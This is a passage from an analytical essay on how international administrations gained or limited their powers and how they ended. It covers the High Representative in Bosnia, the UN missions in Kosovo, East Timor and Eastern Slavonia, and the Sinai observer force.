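Removing officials was different because it did not produce a law for the court to review. In July 2006 the court found that two officials whom Ashdown had dismissed had no effective remedy, and that Bosnia had a duty to seek one from the international bodies responsible. Schwarz-Schilling responded in March 2007 by using his final authority to interpret his own mandate. He ordered that any attempt to set up a domestic review of the High Representative's decisions would count as an attempt to undermine the peace agreement.

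Twenty-six officials dismissed by the High Representative applied to the European Court of Human Rights. In October 2007 the court refused to hear their case, ruling that he had used powers delegated by the Security Council, so the UN was responsible and not Bosnia. The UN is not a party to the European human rights convention, and the Security Council does not hear appeals against dismissals.

When Schmidt resigned in 2026, OHR's *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) noted that no court had revoked his decisions. This is less significant because no court could review all of them.

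### Did the powers make compromise less likely?

The best-known criticism is *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), by Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin of the European Stability Initiative, a think tank. It compared OHR to the British administration of India, where liberal officials believed that good government had to come before self-government. Knaus and Martin accepted that Bosnia had once needed emergency powers. But by 2003 the armies were at peace and Bosnians were voting in free elections, while the High Representative was using his powers more than ever. Outsiders whom Bosnian voters could not remove were setting the political agenda, writing the laws and punishing those who resisted.

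The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, reached a more cautious version of the same view in March 2005. It thought the powers had been justified and beneficial but became more questionable the longer they lasted. It warned that Bosnian politicians had little reason to accept painful compromises when they knew the High Representative could impose a law if they failed to agree. A politician who held out would get the law anyway, without losing votes for compromising, and could blame a foreigner for it. The Commission wanted officials to be removed only on serious grounds, after a fair hearing and with a right of appeal. It recommended phasing the powers out and, until then, asking a panel of independent lawyers to advise on dismissals.

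In May 2026, Serbia's delegate argued at the Security Council that relying on international intervention reduces the incentive to compromise, according to the United Nations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation, High Representative Says*. Serbia has its own reasons for wanting a weaker High Representative, but the Venice Commission has made basically the same argument.

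The defence of the Bonn powers is that there was little compromise for them to discourage. The Bonn conclusions describe widespread obstruction. Housing laws in both entities kept hundreds of thousands of refugees out of their homes. Members of the presidency stayed away from meetings, the Constitutional Court had no money, and trains did not run between the entities. The shared institutions depended on the High Representative even for secretaries. These problems existed before he could impose anything, so the Bonn powers cannot have caused them.

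Housing is probably the defenders' best example. Petritsch imposed uniform property laws in October 1999 and dismissed local officials who would not apply them. Within about five years, the authorities had decided more than 90 percent of some 200,000 claims for the return of homes. The parties responsible for driving people out seem very unlikely to have agreed to this on their own in that time. People who were still displaced in 1999 would have had good reason to prefer an imposed law to waiting for a democratic one.

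That argument is weaker for Ashdown's later reforms, because pressure without imposition sometimes achieved as much. The two entities agreed in 2005 to merge their armies because NATO would not otherwise consider Bosnia for membership. The High Representative had threatened and cajoled, but the parliaments passed the laws. In 2006 party leaders negotiated a package of constitutional changes with American help. It fell two votes short of the required two-thirds majority, much closer than most people would have expected if Bosnia's politicians were incapable of compromise.

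Schwarz-Schilling then announced that he would use the powers as little as possible, which provided a rough test of whether they were the main obstacle to agreement. If they were, agreement should have become easier. Instead reforms stalled, and Milorad Dodik, the new prime minister of Republika Srpska, began talking about a referendum on independence. This counts only slightly against the strongest claims about dependence, because the powers were still available. A party could refuse to compromise and hope that the next High Representative would use them on its behalf. Several years of governing by decree may also have left politicians skilled at lobbying foreigners but with little practice at dealing with one another.

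The two sides are partly talking about different years. Obstruction was a good reason to impose property laws in 1999, but it does not justify leaving an emergency power without an end date or denying dismissed officials an appeal. An independent panel could have reviewed dismissals without giving obstructive politicians a veto.

### From a closing date to "5+2"

In June 2006 the Peace Implementation Council announced that OHR would close on 30 June 2007. In February 2007 it postponed the closure by a year. The parties were deadlocked over police reform, and governments worried about how Bosnian Serbs would react if Kosovo became independent. On 27 February 2008, ten days after Kosovo declared independence, the Steering Board abandoned the date and set conditions for closing instead, somewhat like the standards the UN had earlier set for Kosovo.

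The list became known as "5+2". The five objectives were:

- a lasting division of state property between the central government and lower levels of government;
- a lasting settlement of who owns military property;
- full implementation of an arbitration award on Brčko, a strategically important district that both entities had claimed;
- sound public finances, with an agreed way to share tax revenue;
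- the rule of law, which included a strategy for prosecuting war crimes.

The two further conditions were that Bosnia sign an association agreement with the European Union, which it did in June 2008, and that the Steering Board give a positive assessment of Bosnia's compliance with Dayton. The assessment depends on the judgement of the governments that run OHR, so even if Bosnia met every other condition, a government that wanted to keep the office could still find the situation unsatisfactory.

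State property has been the hardest objective. It includes barracks, forests and public land that belonged to Yugoslavia or the old Bosnian republic. In 2005 Ashdown prohibited anyone from disposing of it until parliament passed a law, which parliament still has not done. Republika Srpska wants to own the property on its territory. Most Bosniak parties want it to belong to the state, and the Constitutional Court has largely agreed with them.

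The people who designed "5+2" seem to have assumed that Bosnian politicians would make concessions to end foreign control. But Serb leaders would have to give up claims to land, and they have some hope of persuading Moscow or Washington to support closing the office without that concession. Many Bosniak leaders want the office to stay because it is their main protection against secession, so they have little reason to offer Republika Srpska a generous property deal that would bring its closure nearer. A law needs support from both entities, so either side can block it. The deadlock harms the country because nobody can safely build on land whose ownership is unsettled, but most of the harm falls on people other than the politicians responsible.

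It is hard to prove that any party holds out for this reason. Many probably just disagree about who should own the land. The effect is the same either way, because the mandate continues until people who disagree about it reach an agreement. The Italian trustees in Somaliland left on a fixed date whether or not the Somalis had settled their border, but in Bosnia the High Representative stays while the property question is unsettled. Nearly seventeen years after adopting the conditions, the Peace Implementation Council (2024) still insisted that "5+2" was necessary for closing the office.

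### Christian Schmidt

When Schmidt, a former German minister, took over as High Representative in August 2021, Russia and China did not recognise him. They argued that the Security Council had to endorse the appointment, which would have given each of them a veto. The Western members replied that the Steering Board made the appointment and that the Council's support was not legally necessary. Security Council Report describes a Russian and Chinese draft resolution of July 2021 that would have accepted Schmidt for one year and then closed the office. It received two votes in favour and thirteen abstentions.

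The European peacekeeping force in Bosnia, by contrast, needs the Security Council to renew its mandate every year. That November, Russia used the renewal to get references to the High Representative removed from the resolution. It had this leverage because the force's mandate would otherwise have expired. The High Representative's mandate had no expiry date, so Russia could not use it in the same way.

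Schmidt used the powers more boldly than anyone had for years. On 2 October 2022, shortly after the polls closed in a general election, he changed how the Federation's parliament would be formed from the results. He wanted to end a deadlock that had kept the Federation's caretaker government in office for four years, but changing the rules after people had voted made it look as if he was choosing the winners. In April 2023 he suspended parts of the Federation's constitution for a day so that a government could take office.

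In July 2023 the High Representative annulled two laws with which Republika Srpska had tried to stop applying his decisions and those of the Constitutional Court. He also amended the criminal code to make defying his decisions an offence. Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, signed the laws anyway. In February 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. The court thus convicted an elected president under a power derived from a clause about who interprets an annex, as that clause was read at Bonn. But Dodik was openly trying to remove half the country from the jurisdiction of its highest court, and it is not obvious what milder measure would have stopped him.

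The conviction alone did not settle the matter, and tensions rose for months. In October 2025 Republika Srpska repealed laws that the Constitutional Court had struck down, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik. According to Security Council Report, American diplomats had been negotiating quietly beforehand. By the following spring Dodik, still the leader of his party, was again demanding powers over the army, border police and taxation. In its report to the Security Council, OHR described a "creeping deconstruction" of state institutions.

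### The search for a successor

Schmidt announced his resignation on 11 May 2026. OHR called it a personal decision, though several media reports suggested that Washington had pressed him to go. He had hoped to leave when "5+2" was complete and the office could close. Since it was still incomplete, he asked the Steering Board to find a successor.

The overseers disagreed widely in the next day's Security Council debate, according to the United Nations' summary. The American delegate wanted a successor with "a far more limited set of responsibilities", who would concentrate on handing over to local leaders. Russia called for the office to close immediately. China considered the Bonn powers special arrangements for a special period and did not want them prolonged. Ministers from France, Germany and Britain travelled to Bosnia before the Steering Board met in June. Katić reported in *Diplomatska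 ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* that all three countries wanted to keep the office's full role, including the Bonn powers.

Two days of talks on a successor to Christian Schmidt ended on 4 June without a choice, according to BSS's *US, Europeans fail to agree on new diplomat overseeing Bosnia peace deal* (2026). The United States and Italy supported Antonio Zanardi Landi, a 76-year-old Italian diplomat, while France, Germany and Britain preferred René Troccaz, a French diplomat. Rathfelder (2026), in *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt*, reported that the three European governments had rejected Zanardi Landi and that Washington was threatening consequences. Slobodna Bosna's *SARAJEVO U CENTRU DIPLOMATSKE BITKE* (2026) reported that neither side was giving up its candidate in December, though the Europeans might consider somebody else from the EU.

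At the end of June the Peace Implementation Council made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, Acting High Representative from 1 July, and aimed to appoint a permanent one by 14 July. It told him to preserve the decisions of all his predecessors and to take all necessary measures within his mandate if anyone challenged them. Crishock assured Bosnians that the office would stay and that the High Representative could still intervene (Jutarnji list, *Američki diplomat Crishock*, 2026). The Steering Board met on 14 July and again failed to choose anyone. Šajinović (2026) wrote in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* that by October the office was without a permanent head for the first time since the war.

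Because the mandate continues by default, the office kept all its legal powers even though the governments could not agree on a successor. If the mandate had needed renewal, the disagreement might have ended it. The powers may still shrink in practice if the person holding them does not want to use them. Gordana Katana, a Bosnian journalist, complained in Sarajevo Times' *Bosnia and Herzegovina before the UN Security Council on October 30* (2026) that Crishock showed a complete lack of interest in what was happening in the country. The Bonn powers grew because one High Representative wanted to read his mandate broadly and powerful governments supported him. A High Representative whom Washington has chosen to do less could read the same text narrowly, and the next one could return to a broad reading.

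The Steering Board met again in Sarajevo on 1 and 2 December 2026. Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) reported on the first day that the question of state property was unresolved and there was still no consensus on a successor. Crishock was still in charge when the meeting ended. In Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026), he called a property law an urgent obligation and urged the winners of October's elections to form governments quickly and make progress on "5+2".

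Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, told the Sarajevo Times that the office should neither close tomorrow nor stay forever. He wants to reconvene the Peace Implementation Council and use the existing machinery one last time, to end the need for it. That would at least let the overseers, rather than the Bosnian parties, make the decision to leave. But the overseers would have to agree on the terms, and for six months they have been unable to agree on a candidate.

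## Kosovo, East Timor and Eastern Slavonia: three ways to end UN rule

The High Representative in Bosnia imposed laws on a country that also had its own elected governments. Between 1996 and 1999 the Security Council went further in three other places, putting a UN official in charge of the whole government in each. UNTAES ran Eastern Slavonia, a part of Croatia along the Danube that Serb rebels had held since 1991. UNMIK ran Kosovo, a mainly Albanian province of Serbia, after NATO's bombing forced Yugoslav troops to leave. UNTAET ran East Timor after its people voted for independence from Indonesia, which had invaded in 1975.

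All three missions answered to the Security Council and held full executive authority, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of their rules for leaving. The comparison is imperfect because the main parties had agreed on the future of Eastern Slavonia and East Timor but not on Kosovo's.

| | Kosovo (UNMIK) | East Timor (UNTAET) | Eastern Slavonia (UNTAES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 1244, June 1999 | 1272, October 1999 | 1037, January 1996 |
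| Authorised size | About 4,700 police, beside some 50,000 NATO-led troops | 8,950 troops and 1,640 police | 5,000 troops, plus observers and police |
| Expiry rule | Continues unless the Council ends it | Lapses unless the Council renews it | Lapses unless the Council renews it, with a limit of two years |
| Agreed outcome | None | Independence | Return to Croatia |
| End of UN rule | In practice 2008, but the mandate is still in force | 20 May 2002 | 15 January 1998 |

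### Kosovo: a mandate that one veto can keep alive

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1244* (1999) passed by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. It set up the UN administration in Kosovo (UNMIK) for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Lawyers call this a reverse veto, because any permanent member can keep UNMIK going even if the other fourteen members want it to end.

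Western governments had a recent reason to want a clause that let the UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) continue without yearly renewal. In February 1999 China had vetoed the renewal of the UN force in neighbouring Macedonia. China argued that Macedonia was now stable, but Macedonia had also just recognised Taiwan. The force's mandate had an end date, so one veto was enough to close it. If UNMIK had needed yearly renewal, Russia or China could have closed it in the same way, or demanded something in return for a vote.

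Resolution 1244 described UNMIK's powers in fairly general terms. UNMIK's first regulation, in July 1999, declared that it held all legislative and executive authority in Kosovo, including control of the courts. A later regulation gave UNMIK and its staff immunity from those courts. From 2006 people could complain to a Human Rights Advisory Panel, which could only make recommendations. The panel upheld complaints from hundreds of people, including Roma whom the UN had housed in camps contaminated with lead, but UNMIK did not pay the compensation the panel recommended.

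The resolution promised Kosovo "substantial autonomy" within Yugoslavia until a political process settled its final status, but it did not specify the outcome or the date. Almost all Albanians wanted independence, and Serbia refused to consider it. The International Peace Institute's *Kosovo in Limbo* argued that this uncertainty made every part of state-building harder than in East Timor, where people knew what they were building. UNMIK could not even choose a legal code without seeming to take sides. It first applied the law in force when it arrived, but Albanian judges refused to use laws they associated with Serbian repression, and in December 1999 UNMIK brought back the 1989 code.

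Michael Steiner, the German diplomat who took over UNMIK in 2002, admitted in a speech on the work of UNMIK that the resolution "leaves unresolved the very cause of the conflict". The mission would help to settle Kosovo's status, he said, "once the time is ripe". Steiner then defined ripeness through a policy called "standards before status". Kosovo had to make progress in eight areas before talks on its future could begin:

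- democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of refugees and the rights of minorities
- the economy
- property rights
- dialogue with Belgrade
- the conduct of the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former guerrillas

There was a good case for this. Albanian extremists had driven many Serbs and Roma out of Kosovo after the war, and it would have been irresponsible to hand the police and courts to a new state without some assurance that it would protect those who remained. But Serbia had little reason to help Kosovo meet standards that would lead to talks on independence. It was also strange for UNMIK to judge the results, since it still controlled the police and courts. If the rule of law was weak, that was partly UNMIK's own failure, but under the policy it was also a reason for UNMIK to stay.

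On 17 March 2004, after news reports blamed Serbs for the drowning of three Albanian boys, Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Nineteen people died in two days and about 4,000 fled. The crowds burned hundreds of houses and about 30 Orthodox churches and monasteries, and attacked UN buildings and vehicles. More than 15,000 NATO-led troops were in Kosovo, but in several places they failed to protect the people under attack.

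The two days of riots confirmed that Serbs were not safe, which under the policy should have postponed talks on status. Instead, the riots brought the talks closer. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide to review the policy, and Eide found that it had lost credibility. In October 2005 he reported that Kosovo's progress on the standards was uneven but advised starting the talks anyway, because a better moment was unlikely to come. Albanians could reasonably conclude that the riots had done more for independence than two years of work on the standards.

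Annan chose Martti Ahtisaari, who had supervised Namibia's transition, to lead the talks. In 2007 Ahtisaari proposed independence under an international representative with the power to annul laws and dismiss officials. Russia would not accept this, so Western governments dropped their draft resolution, and on 17 February 2008 Kosovo declared independence without the Council's approval. About a hundred countries have recognised it. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that the declaration had not broken international law, but it treated Resolution 1244 as still in force.

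Kosovo's constitution of June 2008 left UNMIK nothing to govern. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon reduced the mission on his own authority because the Council could not agree on instructions, and an EU mission took over much of its work with the police and courts. Russia protested that only the Council could change the arrangement. UNMIK lost most of its power without any change to the text of its mandate, much as the High Representative in Bosnia had gained power through a generous reading of his. UN rule in Kosovo ended because the elected government and its foreign supporters stopped accepting UNMIK as the government.

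The international representative proposed in Ahtisaari's plan took up his post with the backing of governments that had recognised Kosovo. He left in September 2012, when those governments decided that Kosovo had substantially carried out the plan. Carrying out the plan was an exit condition, like Bosnia's "5+2", but the governments judging it agreed on what they wanted for Kosovo and were ready to leave.

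### UNMIK in 2026

UNMIK still exists. Peter Due, who became its head in January 2026, told the Council in his first briefing that he had served in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, in 1999 and 2000 (Due, 2026, *Security Council Briefing on UNMIK*). The mission now has a few hundred staff and no troops, although the NATO-led force also operates under Resolution 1244. UNMIK's priorities are security, stability and respect for human rights (United Nations, 2026).

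That report shows how little governing UNMIK still does. Kosovo's election commission twice refused to certify the main Serb party for the December 2025 elections, and a Kosovo appeals panel overturned the refusals. UNMIK joined several embassies in warning against politicising the commission. In the north, Serb mayors returned to office for the first time since 2022 and told UNMIK that municipal buildings were damaged and archives missing. UNMIK cannot order repairs, but a minority that distrusts its government may value being able to report such problems to an outsider.

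The Security Council cannot agree on what to do with UNMIK. In October 2025, according to Periskopi's *UN Security Council discusses Kosovo this month*, the United States called it a "bloated peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers". Denmark and Britain thought a strategic review was overdue, while France supported the mission for as long as it was necessary. Russia opposed any change to its mandate or budget. The United Nations' *Kosovo mission head warns 'mistrust' threatens post-election stability* (2026) reported that the Council was still divided in April, when the American delegate argued that UNMIK should end.

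In October 2026 the United States again asked for UNMIK to close, and Russia and China objected (Sufaj 2026, *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*). Russia wanted a stronger mission, according to *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026). Russia and China could block the closure because of a clause that had protected the mission from them in 1999.

They also disagree about whether the work is finished. The United States has argued that UNMIK "has achieved its original mandate" and that the UN's ordinary country staff could do the rest. UNMIK has finished running Kosovo and setting up its institutions, but not its final task, since Serbia, Russia and China still do not accept Kosovo's independence. These three countries value the mission regardless of what its staff do, because closing it would suggest that Kosovo's status was settled. Kosovo's foreign minister, Glauk Konjufca, wants to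 send that message, and asked the Council to turn UNMIK into an office that would help Kosovo join the UN, according to Kosovo Online's *Konjufca*.

The General Assembly votes on UNMIK's budget, and no member has a veto there, so members who want the mission to shrink could try to cut its funding, as happened to the first Congo mission. Even if they succeeded, the mandate would remain in force.

### East Timor: an agreed goal and a short timetable

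In a UN-run vote on 30 August 1999, 78.5 percent of East Timorese voters chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the territory's buildings. An Australian-led force restored order, Indonesia accepted the result, and on 25 October the Security Council created UNTAET. Resolution 1272 explicitly gave the mission all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice, so its head did not have to infer those powers. The mission's initial mandate ran until 31 January 2001, and the Council renewed it twice.

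Sérgio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN official, governed the territory. In August 2001 voters elected an assembly to write a constitution. In October the Council endorsed the assembly's request for independence on 20 May 2002, as the United Nations' *Council Endorses Proposal to Declare East Timor's Independence 20 May 2002* records. UN rule ended that day, after less than thirty-one months. No one had to certify that East Timor was ready. Indonesia had given up its claim, Timorese leaders wanted power, and The Foreign Service Journal (2006) notes that several Council members were eager to wind down the mission, which was costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

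UNTAET's critics objected more to how it governed than to when it left. Jarat Chopra, an academic who had headed its district administration, resigned in 2000 after disagreements with the mission's leaders. Spiked's *East Timor* (2006) quotes him comparing the UN's legal position there to that of a "pre-constitutional monarch in a sovereign kingdom". One official made the laws, carried them out and appointed the judges. Chopra's *Building State Failure in East Timor* (2002) concluded that the UN had "given birth to a failed state", with human development close to that of countries that had collapsed.

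Chopra recognised that outsiders might take complete control to break with an abusive past. But in East Timor the abusive government had already left, and UNTAET was keeping out the people who would have to govern next. Chopra instead recommended "participatory intervention", in which local people would help run the administration from the start. The journalist James Traub, in an essay reproduced by Global Policy Forum, was more sympathetic and called UNTAET "benevolent colonialism". He did not doubt its benevolence, but he wondered whether the UN was a competent colonial power and whether anyone could create lasting institutions in a few years.

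Vieira de Mello did share power, though slowly. He appointed a mainly Timorese advisory council in December 1999, divided a cabinet equally between Timorese and foreigners in July 2000, and handed the ministries to an all-Timorese cabinet in September 2001. The following month he told the Security Council that the government was making all administrative decisions. But he also warned that UNTAET's budget was about ten times the national budget, so when the mission left, the new state would lose most of the help it was using. By independence, Timorese ministers had been in full charge of their departments for eight months.

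East Timor still had too few trained people years later. The American Interest's *Dili in a Pickle* (2006) reported that the finance ministry employed no Timorese lawyers, accountants or economists. Chopra's wording was too strong in 2002, since the new state had a freely elected government and was at peace, but he was right that the UN had trained too few successors.

### Did the UN leave East Timor too early?

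Early in 2006 several hundred soldiers from the west of the country protested that easterners, who dominated the army's leadership, discriminated against them. In March the army's commander dismissed nearly 600 of them, more than a third of the force. A demonstration in Dili, the capital, turned into a riot at the end of April. In May the army and the police fought each other, and soldiers shot dead unarmed police officers who were leaving their headquarters under UN escort. The interior minister, Rogerio Lobato, had handed out weapons to civilians. At least thirty-seven people died and about 150,000 fled their homes. Australian-led troops returned, and the prime minister resigned.

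The obvious explanation is that the UN left before the state could function without it. Engel (2007) thought that a lack of transition strategies was perhaps the greatest contributor to the instability. But the UN left East Timor in several steps. It gave up executive authority in May 2002 but stayed responsible for security until May 2004. The last peacekeeping troops left in May 2005, after the Council had rejected Annan's advice to keep a small back-up force. The army and police collapsed within a year of the troops' departure and four years after UN rule had ended, so the departure of the troops is a much more plausible cause than the end of UN rule.

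The quarrel began while the UN was governing. In 2001 UNTAET had approved an army built around former guerrillas, many of them from the east. It had also hired several hundred former members of the Indonesian police for the new police force, so the two forces distrusted each other from the start. *Situational Ignorance*, a study of UN work on security in East Timor, notes that people had praised the intervention as a model before 2006. It treats the failure of the police and army as evidence that the UN had prepared them badly.

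A few more years of the same kind of rule would therefore probably not have prevented the crisis. They might have helped if the UN had spent them training Timorese officials and reforming the army, but it could have done that without executive authority. Kosovo is also evidence that longer rule would not have been enough, because its worst riots came in the fifth year of UN government, with thousands of foreign troops in the territory.

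Leaving without a back-up force looks more like a mistake. Soldiers might have hesitated to attack the police if foreign troops had been nearby, and in 2006 the Australians stopped most of the fighting between soldiers and police soon after arriving. But a small force could not have settled the soldiers' complaint, and Timorese leaders decided to dismiss the protesters and arm civilians.

The UN returned in August 2006 with a new mission, UNMIT, which had up to about 1,600 police. UNMIT took over policing while the elected government continued to govern. It handed back the last police responsibilities in 2011 and left at the end of 2012. Governments have since changed through elections. The relapse was serious, but the UN repaired the damage with a much narrower mandate than the one it gave up in 2002.

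### Eastern Slavonia: two years at most

In 1995 the Croatian army recaptured almost all the land that Serb rebels had held since 1991, and most of the Serbs living there fled. Eastern Slavonia, which bordered Serbia, was the only large area the rebels still held. Its Serb leaders saw that they would get no help from Belgrade, and on 12 November 1995 they signed an agreement to return the region to Croatia. According to the United Nations' *Brief Chronology*, they and Croatia asked the Security Council to set up an administration to govern the region for twelve months, a term that either side could extend to two years.

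Resolution 1037, of January 1996, reaffirmed that Eastern Slavonia belonged to Croatia. This settled who would take over from the UN and meant that the UN administrator could not build a separate state. A draft by the UN Security Council (1996) gave the administrator overall authority over the mission's civilians and soldiers, whereas in Kosovo NATO would command the troops. Jacques Klein, an American diplomat and air force general, took the post.

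UNTAES was at full strength on 20 May, with 5,349 uniformed personnel, and began disarming the region the next day. Within a month local Serb forces had removed or surrendered all their heavy weapons. UN observers counted 93 tanks, 107 artillery pieces and 123 mortars leaving between March and June. The mission then bought back more than 15,000 smaller weapons with Croatian money, helped Croatia issue residents identity papers, and ran local elections in April 1997. A new Serb party won outright majorities in 11 of the 28 municipalities, so Serbs would have some elected representation under Croatian rule.

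The Council extended the mission twice, by six months each time, up to the two-year limit. In July 1997 it also approved a plan to hand over executive authority gradually as Croatia met its commitments. Croatia did not meet them that summer. It tried to ignore the election results by using the 1991 census to allocate posts in local institutions, and it was slow to remove obstacles to Serbs' return (United Nations, 1997). William Walker, by then the administrator, decided in the autumn that he could not yet transfer authority. In October and November Croatia made what Annan called a major effort. Western governments had been holding up loans to Croatia that year, so the UN's refusal was probably not the only reason for this effort.

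By December everyone agreed that Croatia had still not fulfilled all its promises. Yugoslavia, which spoke up for the Serbs, considered the mission far from complete. Annan recommended ending it on schedule, though he wrote of a "clear risk" that this might look premature in retrospect if other organisations did not stay involved. UNTAES closed on 15 January 1998, and the Council left 180 police monitors to watch the Croatian police for a single period of up to nine months. The monitors could report abuses but had no power to govern. In June Oberg (1998) found the UN police, a few civilian staff and fewer than 200 people from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) there, while Croatia held all executive authority. The UN police left in October, and the OSCE took over the monitoring.

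In his final report, Annan noted that there had been no large outflow of refugees during UN rule. Tens of thousands of Serbs left afterwards because of intimidation, a lack of jobs, and uncertainty about their homes and pensions, though nobody has an exact count. About 146,000 people in the region, most of them Serbs, had received Croatian citizenship papers by late 1997. The 2001 census found only about 60,000 Serbs in the two counties that contain the region, although those counties also cover land the UN never governed.

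Many of those who left had fled to Eastern Slavonia from other parts of Croatia during the war. Some were going home, which was one of the aims of the agreement. Others went to Serbia because they did not trust Croatia. Their departure is a drawback of the UN leaving on time, and a longer presence might have kept some of them. But UNTAES prevented an attack like those of 1995, when up to 200,000 Serbs fled in a few days, and there has been no fighting in the region since.

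### "No Exit Without Strategy"

Several times in the 1990s, the UN closed a mission or cut it back and violence returned. The Security Council discussed this in November 2000 in a debate called "No exit without strategy". According to the United Nations' *Security Council Discusses Exit Strategies for Peacekeeping Operations* (2000), the British representative complained that the Council, the Secretary-General and the countries providing troops endlessly shifted responsibility to one another. Ivan Šimonović, Croatia's ambassador, cited Eastern Slavonia as a success and credited the Council's constant focus on a clear final objective (Šimonović, in *No Exit without Strategy*). Croatia had a stake in that objective, which was to return its territory, but his explanation fits the record.

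Annan answered the following April with the United Nations' *No exit without strategy* (2001). He argued that the Council should judge a withdrawal by whether the peace would last without the mission. Inside a country, this meant that people could settle their conflicts through institutions instead of fighting. Preparing for that could require new police, courts, elections, jobs and schools. A mission following this advice would have much to do before it could leave, and Annan wanted other UN agencies to continue some of the work long afterwards.

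Annan's main evidence against ending missions on a fixed date was the force in Macedonia, whose renewal China had vetoed. *No Exit Without Strategy* said the force had apparently deterred attacks across the border until it closed in 1999. By the time Annan wrote, armed groups operating from Kosovo were fighting in the same border areas, and he thought even a smaller force might have prevented this. This is a fair criticism of an expiry rule that lets one government close a useful mission for reasons of its own. But if missions continued by default, one government would have just as much power to keep a useless mission open.

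Annan also compared Kosovo with East Timor while the UN was still governing both. East Timor was a much clearer case, because UNTAET would prepare it for independence and then close. He warned that the new state would need a follow-on mission with soldiers and police, and help with its civil service, and that the effort could be wasted if the world lost interest. UNMIK could leave Kosovo only after an agreement on final status, and he saw no prospect of one with enough support. Until then he saw no alternative to keeping UNMIK there, although he recognised that its mandate conflicted with what most people in Kosovo wanted.

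Later events supported him on both points, but they also exposed a weakness in making withdrawal depend on conditions. Annan advised the Council to discuss frankly whether to renew, shrink or close a mission as its mandate approached expiry. UNMIK's mandate has no expiry date, so members can discuss the mission twice a year without having to decide anything. In its reply, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2001), the UN Security Council agreed that a "major criterion" for withdrawal was the successful completion of the mandate. This criterion works only if the mandate sets a task that the mission and the parties can complete. UNTAES could disarm the Serb forces and hold an election, but UNMIK could not make Serbia and Kosovo agree.

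Conditions also have less force when the host government can tell the mission to leave. Boutellis (2012), in *UN Peacekeeping Transitions*, describes how Chad asked UN peacekeepers to leave in 2010, before it had met the Council's benchmarks for their withdrawal. The Council set new benchmarks and then closed the mission by the end of the year. In Kosovo, UNMIK had authority under Chapter VII and did not need the consent of the people it governed, so neither they nor their elected leaders could require it to leave by withdrawing consent.

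Eastern Slavonia combined a deadline with conditions. Croatia's conduct determined how quickly it received executive authority, but the two-year limit determined when the UN left. The conditions gave the UN some leverage during the second year, but Croatia could not lose the region by failing to meet them, and the local Serbs could not keep the UN there indefinitely by obstructing them. Some promises remained unfulfilled because the leverage weakened as the deadline approached. This arrangement also depends on having a government to hand over to. In Kosovo in 1999, a two-year limit would have expired with the status dispute unresolved, and Yugoslavia could have claimed the right to send its police and army back.

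For such cases Annan suggested asking whether a smaller mission with no time limit might be the best choice. UNMIK has more or less become one. Its mandate has lasted twenty-seven years, but most of its powers have passed to people whom voters in Kosovo can remove, so its long stay is much less objectionable than it would have been under Steiner. The Council has never formally withdrawn the powers that UNMIK claimed in 1999. They go unused mainly because Kosovo and its allies would refuse to let the UN use them.

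## Sinai, Cyprus, Solomon Islands and Rwanda: how missions stayed limited and what it cost

Unlike the High Representative in Bosnia, some interveners have kept to a small task for decades, or held wide powers and then left. This section compares the rules that limited them and the harm such limits can allow. In Rwanda in 1994, a UN force kept to a narrow mandate while a genocide went on around it.

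### Sinai: a force that belongs to the two sides

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and agreed to return it in the 1979 peace treaty. Neither government wanted the other to use the desert to prepare an attack. The treaty therefore divided Sinai into three zones, with tighter limits on Egyptian troops and weapons nearer the border, and also limited Israeli forces in a narrow strip inside Israel. UN soldiers were to check that both armies complied.

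In May 1967 Egypt asked an earlier UN force to leave, the UN agreed, and war broke out within three weeks. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel was meant to prevent a repetition. According to the text in Brookings' *Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty, March 26, 1979* (2016), the two governments promised not to request the UN's withdrawal. Unless both agreed otherwise, the force could be removed only if the Security Council approved, with all five permanent members voting in favour.

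The Council could not agree to create the force. President Jimmy Carter had promised an alternative if that happened, and in August 1981 Egypt and Israel signed a protocol setting up the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) outside the UN. It started work on 25 April 1982, the day Israel completed its withdrawal.

Under the protocol, which the MFO publishes, the force runs checkpoints and observation posts, patrols near the border and inspects both sides' deployments at least twice a month. If either government demands an extra inspection, the force must carry it out within 48 hours. When the force confirms a violation, it tells both governments within a day, and the one responsible has 48 hours to correct it. The force cannot punish a government that refuses. It leaves passports and customs to national officials, and its soldiers report anyone they find planning violence to the local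 police.

The force also has to ensure free passage through the Strait of Tiran, Israel's route from the port of Eilat to the Red Sea, and this task might require more than reporting. Egypt closed the strait in 1967, which helped start the war. Israel has counted on the MFO to enforce the right of passage if necessary, but Egypt has never tested this.

The protocol also tells the MFO to "employ its best efforts to prevent any violation", which is the kind of phrase that grew in Somalia and Bosnia. It has not grown much in Sinai, and the rest of the protocol helps to explain why:

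- The two governments settle disputes about what the protocol means, by negotiation and then by conciliation or arbitration. In Bosnia the High Representative had the final word on his own mandate.
- They appoint the director-general and can replace her before her four-year term is up. They also have to approve her choice of commander.
- They approve the budget every year, and between them they pay whatever nobody else does.
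- The infantry may not exceed 2,000 troops.
- Either government can ask for a review of the arrangements, but any change needs both.

The Foreign Service Journal compares the protocol to a constitution. If so, the governments it governs can amend it whenever they both want to.

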